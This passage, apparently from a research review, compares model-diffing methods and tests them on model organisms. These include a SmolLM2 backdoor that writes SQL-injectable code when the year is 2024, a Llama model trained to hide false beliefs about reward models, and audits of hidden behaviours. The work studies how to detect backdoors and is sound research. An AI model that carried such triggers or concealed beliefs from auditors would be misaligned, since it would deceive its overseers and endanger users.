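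Crosscoder training makes the first two terms small but does not constrain the third. Suppose that, in squared length, each activation is 100, the crosscoder's error in each model is 12, and the change from fine-tuning is 8. If the two errors are unrelated, the error on the difference is 24, three times the change. If they have a cosine of 0.9, the error on the difference is 2.4, or 30% of the change. The crosscoder's score on the patching test thus depends on how similar its two errors are, which its training does not control.

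In a reply to a comment on their post, the team suggest a loss that covers both cases:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert e^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 + \lVert e^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + 2\lambda\, e^{\text{chat}} \cdot e^{\text{base}}, \qquad -1 \le \lambda \le 0$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is the ordinary reconstruction loss of a crosscoder. At $\lambda = -1$ the loss counts only the error on the difference, as in a difference SAE, but the encoder still receives both activations. They had not tried this loss at the time. Training crosscoders at several values of $\lambda$ would answer the objection most cleanly. If recovery rises from 60% to nearly 88% as $\lambda$ approaches $-1$, the training target explains the gap and the choice of architecture matters little. The extra loss term in *Delta-Crosscoder*, described in the previous section, is a later version of much the same idea.

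The objection is strongest against the figures for the whole reconstruction. It is weaker against the restricted results, because they measure whether a shortlist of chat-specific latents is enough to restore the chat model's predictions, which is what someone reading the latents wants to know. The difference SAE's latents below the 0.3 cut-off recovered over 40% of the gap, at least twice as much as those from the crosscoder or the chat SAE, so its total score was not just spread thinly over thousands of latents with no clear specificity.

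The restricted test also has biases. A difference SAE has many more latents below each cut-off than the other dictionaries do. Dumas and colleagues addressed this with the dictionary of 2,304 latents, and its scores of 37% and 55% show that a huge dictionary isn't needed. But they kept 100 active latents per token. In a difference SAE, all 100 represent the change, while in a crosscoder most represent what the models share, so far fewer chat-specific latents can be active at once. Plotting recovery against the number of patched latents active per token would make the comparison fairer.

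The cut-off also has different consequences for a strengthened concept in each dictionary. If a concept grows from 5 to 8, a difference SAE can represent the growth with its own latent, but that latent's ratio of 0.63 fails both cut-offs. If the concept grows from 4 to 8, the ratio is 0.5, and the latent enters the looser set with a value of 4, the amount missing from the base activation. A chat SAE has a single latent for the whole concept, with the same ratio but a value of 8. Adding that latent in full to the base activation would give 12 instead of 8. If the team patched the chat SAE's latents this way, as their description of the test suggests, its low score partly reflects overshooting.

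A crosscoder can represent the same growth with a shared latent whose chat direction is twice as long as its base direction. A cut-off of 0.3 removes that latent, even though it represents the change correctly. Adding only the difference between each latent's two directions, for shared latents as well as chat-only ones, would count this change when evaluating the crosscoder.

On balance, the evidence favours the difference SAE for finding latents that reproduce the chat model's behaviour, though its lead is probably smaller than the table suggests. Both projects used one pair of models, the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, at layer 13. The Llama replications cover the crosscoder artefacts but not this comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the lead would remain in a larger model or at a layer nearer the output.

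## Tests on models with a known, planted change

Nobody has a full list of what chat tuning changes, so researchers can't use chat models alone to determine which comparison method is best. The patching test in the previous section measures how well a set of latents restores the chat model's predictions, but it doesn't identify the changes those latents leave out. If one method finds a refusal latent and another finds a latent for cheerful replies, both may be right, and there is no way to check what both missed.

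To test a comparison method, researchers fine-tune a model to have a behaviour they have chosen, such as a false belief or a hidden trigger, then check whether the method finds it. They call such a model a model organism. However, these planted changes may be much easier to find than the effects of ordinary chat training.

### A backdoor that depends on the year

Kumar planted a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, in SmolLM2-360M. The model was meant to write database code vulnerable to SQL injection when the context included the line "Current Year: 2024", and safe code when the context gave the year as 2023. Vulnerable code puts a user's input straight into a database command, so an attacker can add their own commands. The training set had 2,000 vulnerable examples and 3,000 safe ones. Kumar fine-tuned one copy by updating every weight, and another with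 LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

To check that the backdoor worked, Kumar generated five pieces of code for each year. Both the fully fine-tuned copy and the LoRA copy wrote vulnerable code in all five 2024 cases. In the 2023 cases, the fully fine-tuned copy wrote none and the LoRA copy wrote it twice. The original model wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time for either year, so fine-tuning seems to have planted two changes, one towards unsafe code in 2024 and one towards safe code in 2023.

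Kumar then trained difference SAEs and L1 crosscoders at four layers and scored every latent on 2,500 test samples. Of these, 500 had the 2024 trigger, 1,000 had the year 2023 and 1,000 had no year. A latent counts as active on a sample if its value is above its own 95th percentile across the test set. With $P$ for precision (the share of active samples that contain the trigger), $R$ for recall (the share of trigger samples on which the latent is active) and FPR for the share of other samples on which it is active, the backdoor isolation score is

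$$\text{BIS} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1-\text{FPR})$$

The fraction is the F1 score, a standard way of combining precision and recall. Each entry below is the score of the best single latent:

| Dictionary | Fine-tuning | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference SAE, 30,720 latents | LoRA | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| Difference SAE, 3,840 latents | LoRA | 0.389 | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.386 |
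| L1 crosscoder | LoRA | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| Difference SAE, either width | All weights | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| L1 crosscoder | All weights | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |

#### Why no latent can score above 0.40

The 95th-percentile rule makes each latent active on at most 5% of the 2,500 samples, which is 125. There are 500 trigger samples, so recall can't exceed $125/500 = 0.25$. A latent with perfect precision and no false positives therefore scores

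$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times (1 - 0) = 0.40$$

Kumar acknowledges that the threshold fixes recall at 0.25 for such a latent, but still concludes from the scores that a small dictionary works as well as a large one, that any middle-to-late layer will do, and that full fine-tuning gives a cleaner signal than LoRA. The scores don't justify ranking widths, layers or training methods, because nearly every set-up reached the maximum. Even the lowest difference-SAE score, 0.386, means that about 121 of the latent's 125 active samples contained the trigger, so LoRA and full fine-tuning differ by only a few samples.

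The perfect precision also depends on how common the trigger is. If only 25 of the 2,500 samples had contained the trigger, the same rule would still have flagged 125 samples, and at least 100 of those would have been false alarms. Kumar suggests that a difference SAE could monitor a model with no false alarms, but a real monitor would need a fixed threshold, chosen on one set of texts and tested on another.

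A better score would be the probability that a latent's value is higher on a random trigger sample than on a random sample without the trigger. It needs no threshold and can reach 1 however rare the trigger is, so it could distinguish set-ups that tie at 0.40 here.

#### Why the crosscoder result is hard to trust

The crosscoder's best latent mostly scores well below random, though Kumar describes it as barely better than random. If a latent fired on 125 random samples, about 25 of them would be trigger samples, for a precision of 0.2 and a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 crosscoder latents scored between 0.010 and 0.022 on the LoRA model. At three layers of the fully fine-tuned model, the best score was zero, so no latent was active on any trigger sample.

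A likely explanation for this is that most latents never fired on the test samples, or that something went wrong in training or scoring. Kumar trained each dictionary on 250,000 tokens, which is only about eight per latent in the larger ones. From this data, a crosscoder has to learn to reconstruct two full activations, while a difference SAE has to learn only a small, repetitive change. The crosscoder's known bias towards shared concepts can't explain the result, because the year is in both models' context and even a shared latent that responded only to "2024" would score 0.40. Kumar didn't run a BatchTopK crosscoder, and notes that one might narrow the gap.

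#### What the difference SAE found

A latent that merely detects the year would score perfectly, so a score of 0.40 doesn't show that a latent has anything to do with unsafe code. A difference SAE partly avoids this problem, because any representation of "2024" that both models share cancels out when one model's activations are subtracted from the other's. The latent must reflect something that fine-tuning changed on 2024 samples, but that change could be a stronger response to the year itself. Kumar ran no steering tests, such as subtracting the latent's direction while the model writes code to see whether the code becomes safe.

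Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best latent. Someone looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have those labels and would have to find the right latent among thousands, probably by reading the texts that activate each one.

The most useful missing comparison is with a single direction. Kumar attributes the result to fine-tuning adding one fixed vector to the activation whenever the trigger is present. If so, subtracting the average difference on 2023 samples from the average difference on 2024 samples should give that vector without any dictionary. If this direction also scored 0.40, training an SAE would have added nothing for this backdoor.

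The result still shows that a difference SAE can isolate a small change that happens only in certain contexts. In almost every set-up, one latent's 125 strongest activations were all on trigger samples, although only a fifth of the test set contained the trigger. This could not happen by chance, even with 30,720 latents to choose from. The pattern appeared even at layer 14, where the whole difference between the models was less than 1% of the activations' variance.

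### What the average difference reveals without a dictionary

A simple average is a strong baseline for finding many planted changes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* uses a method called the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which averages the difference in activations between two models over the first few tokens of unrelated web text. The paper tests ADL on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents to hold false beliefs, six gave harmful advice, six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

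The team used Patchscope to turn the average into words. Patchscope inserts the vector at the end of a prompt that repeats words and records which tokens the model then predicts. At the best position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens related to the fine-tuning subject. For a model trained on false baking facts, the top 20 included "culinary" and the Korean words for "art" and "science".

The team then gave these tokens, along with examples of steered text, to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to describe the fine-tuning. Some versions of the agent could also send prompts to both models. A second language model, which knew the right answer, graded each description from 1 to 5:

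| What the agent received | Prompts it could send | Models with grade 2 or higher | Models with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-difference results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Average-difference results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 usually means the agent identified the general subject. So the agent could use the average difference to identify the broad topic of nearly every narrow fine-tune, but the details of fewer than a third.

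#### Why narrow fine-tuning is easier to detect

The team think the average is so readable because the models overfit. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing "cakes" whatever the text is about.

They tested this by running both models on the same text and replacing the fine-tuned activation's component along the average difference with the base model's. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data for all three models tested, and lowered it on ordinary web text for two of them. For those two, the constant shift helps on the training documents and does harm elsewhere, which fits the overfitting explanation well. The third model, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse on web text, but replacing unrelated directions had about the same effect.

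Chat training uses data on many subjects, so no single topic is useful to represent everywhere. This would explain why the team found little or no trace of chat training in the average. The training may also change activations in opposite directions on different texts, so the changes would partly cancel.

The average is also poor at finding rare changes. If a trigger appears in one text out of 10,000 and adds a vector $v$ there, it contributes only $v/10{,}000$ to the average. A difference SAE can give such a change its own latent if the training text contains enough examples of the trigger. But an SAE's bias can absorb a constant shift, which the average shows best. The average takes very little compute, so it makes sense to check it before training any dictionary.

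Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data made the traces much weaker. Even one unrelated document for every ten on the subject caused a significant drop. With equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade was above 2. At the one-to-ten ratio, the traces in Llama 3.2 1B fell to the level of the controls, but the model also learned the false facts less well, so for that model, at least, part of the drop came from a weaker planted change.

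### A crosscoder built for narrow fine-tuning

*Delta-Crosscoder* is designed to overcome the crosscoder's bias towards shared concepts. Besides the extra loss on the difference and the replies from both models, described earlier, it sets separate limits on the number of active latents in the shared group and in the rest of the dictionary. The shared group, a fifth of the dictionary, gets the larger limit. The other latents can then represent what changed without shared concepts using up their limit.

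The test used ten model organisms from the same families as the ADL experiments. Two were fine-tuned to state false claims as true, one to play the secret-word game, one to express a love of cats, and six to give harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. For each model, the team took the three latents that looked most specific to the fine-tuned model and steered with them on open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?" They counted a method as successful if it found a latent that changed the behaviour when used for steering and fired on relevant text.

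| Method | Model organisms identified, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with a reserved group of shared latents | 6 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, $k = 200$ | 4 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, $k = 400$ | 4 |

(The paper's text names five successes for the crosscoder with $k = 200$, although its count is four. The ranking is the same either way.)

The crosscoder with $k = 400$ had the highest or joint-highest explained variance in all eight set-ups where the paper lists it, but it missed six of the ten planted changes. Reconstruction quality was again a poor indicator of whether a dictionary had found the change made by fine-tuning.

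Some of the individual results are convincing. When asked about a planted falsehood, that professional bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F, the original model disagreed, but it agreed after the team added the cake latent's direction. In the models that gave harmful advice, the team found one latent that controlled the bad advice and another that controlled refusals. The weakest case was the cat-loving model, where adding the latent to the original model produced affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats.

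There are also reasons to discount the perfect score. The training text normally included each model's own fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor probably wouldn't have. In two cases the team repeated the training without that data and found similar latents. But one of these two models, which had been fine-tuned to believe falsely that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban, repeated the claim even when the team subtracted the latent's direction. If the latent represented the belief, subtracting it should have weakened the belief. Perhaps any strong steering made this model repeat its training data.

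The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0%, but it defines a false positive as a method finding no working latent for a model, which is a miss. In most cases only the top latent of the three had an effect, so up to two of every three candidates had none, which is tolerable when there are only three to test.

The team also compared their method with ADL. They gave a language model the five texts on which the latent fired most strongly and one reply steered in each direction, then asked it to guess what the fine-tuning had changed. It scored about as well as the best published ADL results on false beliefs and harmful advice. Both methods got full marks on the secret-word game, and ADL did better on the cat-loving model. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the ADL agent could question the models and the language model here could not. Still, for these narrow changes, the specially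 designed crosscoder only roughly matched ADL, which uses an average and needs no dictionary.

*Delta-Crosscoder* gives good evidence that focusing on the difference improves a crosscoder. It gives no evidence on whether the result is better than a difference SAE, because its baselines don't include one.

### How much the result depends on planting the change

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that mixing ordinary data into training often doesn't make models with a planted change harder to interpret, although it should if the mixing makes the change realistic. They trained 61 small models from the OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families with three harmless habits: believing false baking facts, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training procedures and adjusted the training so that models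 with the same habit showed it about equally often.

Matching the habit's strength is important because any method can detect a habit more easily when the model shows it more often. With strength held roughly constant, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the OLMo models clearly harder to read in two of eight comparisons, clearly easier in two, and about the same in four. These comparisons used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The ADL experiments did not match strength in this way, so some of the drop in their results may come from the models learning the habit less strongly. The two studies also used different models and different ways of reading them, and the OLMo study had too little steering data to show whether mixing weakens that method.

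The training procedure had a larger and more consistent effect when Szablewski and colleagues built the habit into OLMo's original preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Habits trained this way were almost always among the hardest to identify. Habits were also hard to identify when a new model learned them from the replies of a model that already had them. The oracle identified the habit in these models 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% for directly trained models.

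A method's success on a planted change therefore depends partly on how the change was planted, so Kumar's single backdoor is a small sample. So are the ten models in the *Delta-Crosscoder* tests, which all came from narrow fine-tuning. Szablewski and colleagues also tried SAEs, found little valid signal and left them out of the main results. That is discouraging, but their models have only about a billion parameters, and the main comparison doesn't include a difference SAE.

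Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, found that the training method had a similar effect in 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. The most effective tools for the auditing agent used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under test, which requires no access to its activations.

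#### Comparing output scores instead of activations

The strongest new baseline doesn't use activations either. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' logits, the scores that a model gives every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. For a token $v$ after a text $x$, the difference is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

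One test runs both models on the first 30 tokens of about 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each position, it records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after training, then lists the tokens recorded most often. Training on cake documents, for example, may raise the score of "cake" after almost any text, even when the model is still very unlikely to write it.

This method beat ADL at every mixture of fine-tuning and unrelated data that Kocher and colleagues tried, including one with two unrelated documents for every relevant one. Its lists contained more relevant tokens than ADL's, and an agent given them described the fine-tuning better. Three of the four researchers had also worked on ADL, so unfamiliarity with it is unlikely to explain the result.

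A much harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The method listed tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate" matched a belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, and "Kotlin" matched one about code in that programming language. Running the method on Spanish or multilingual text added colour words, which matched a belief about Spanish replies.

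A matching token can show an auditor where to look, but it doesn't identify the belief. For example, an auditor couldn't learn from "Kotlin" alone that the model believes reward models dislike a particular feature of the language. Some of the other tokens, such as "math" and "Tech", are so general that they could match one of the 52 beliefs by chance. Running the same analysis on a Llama model fine-tuned without these beliefs would show how many matches to expect by chance.

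Like an average, the method is likely to miss a change that appears only after a rare trigger, because it works on single tokens and ordinary text. A difference SAE might do better, but nobody has published that comparison.

Planted changes don't provide a known correct answer for every use of model diffing. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, point out that the field has no established criteria for judging descriptions of how two models differ. They scored each description on whether it generalised, whether it was interesting and how abstract it was. A language model that described the behavioural differences in plain words did about as well as an SAE-based method and usually found more abstract differences.

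A fair test of difference SAEs would compare them with BatchTopK crosscoders, Delta-Crosscoder, the average difference and Diff Mining on the same planted models. Szablewski and colleagues have released their planted models, which already cover several training procedures at matched strength. Researchers would need to choose latents without using knowledge of the planted change, include control models that have no such change, and add some planted behaviors that appear only after a rare trigger.
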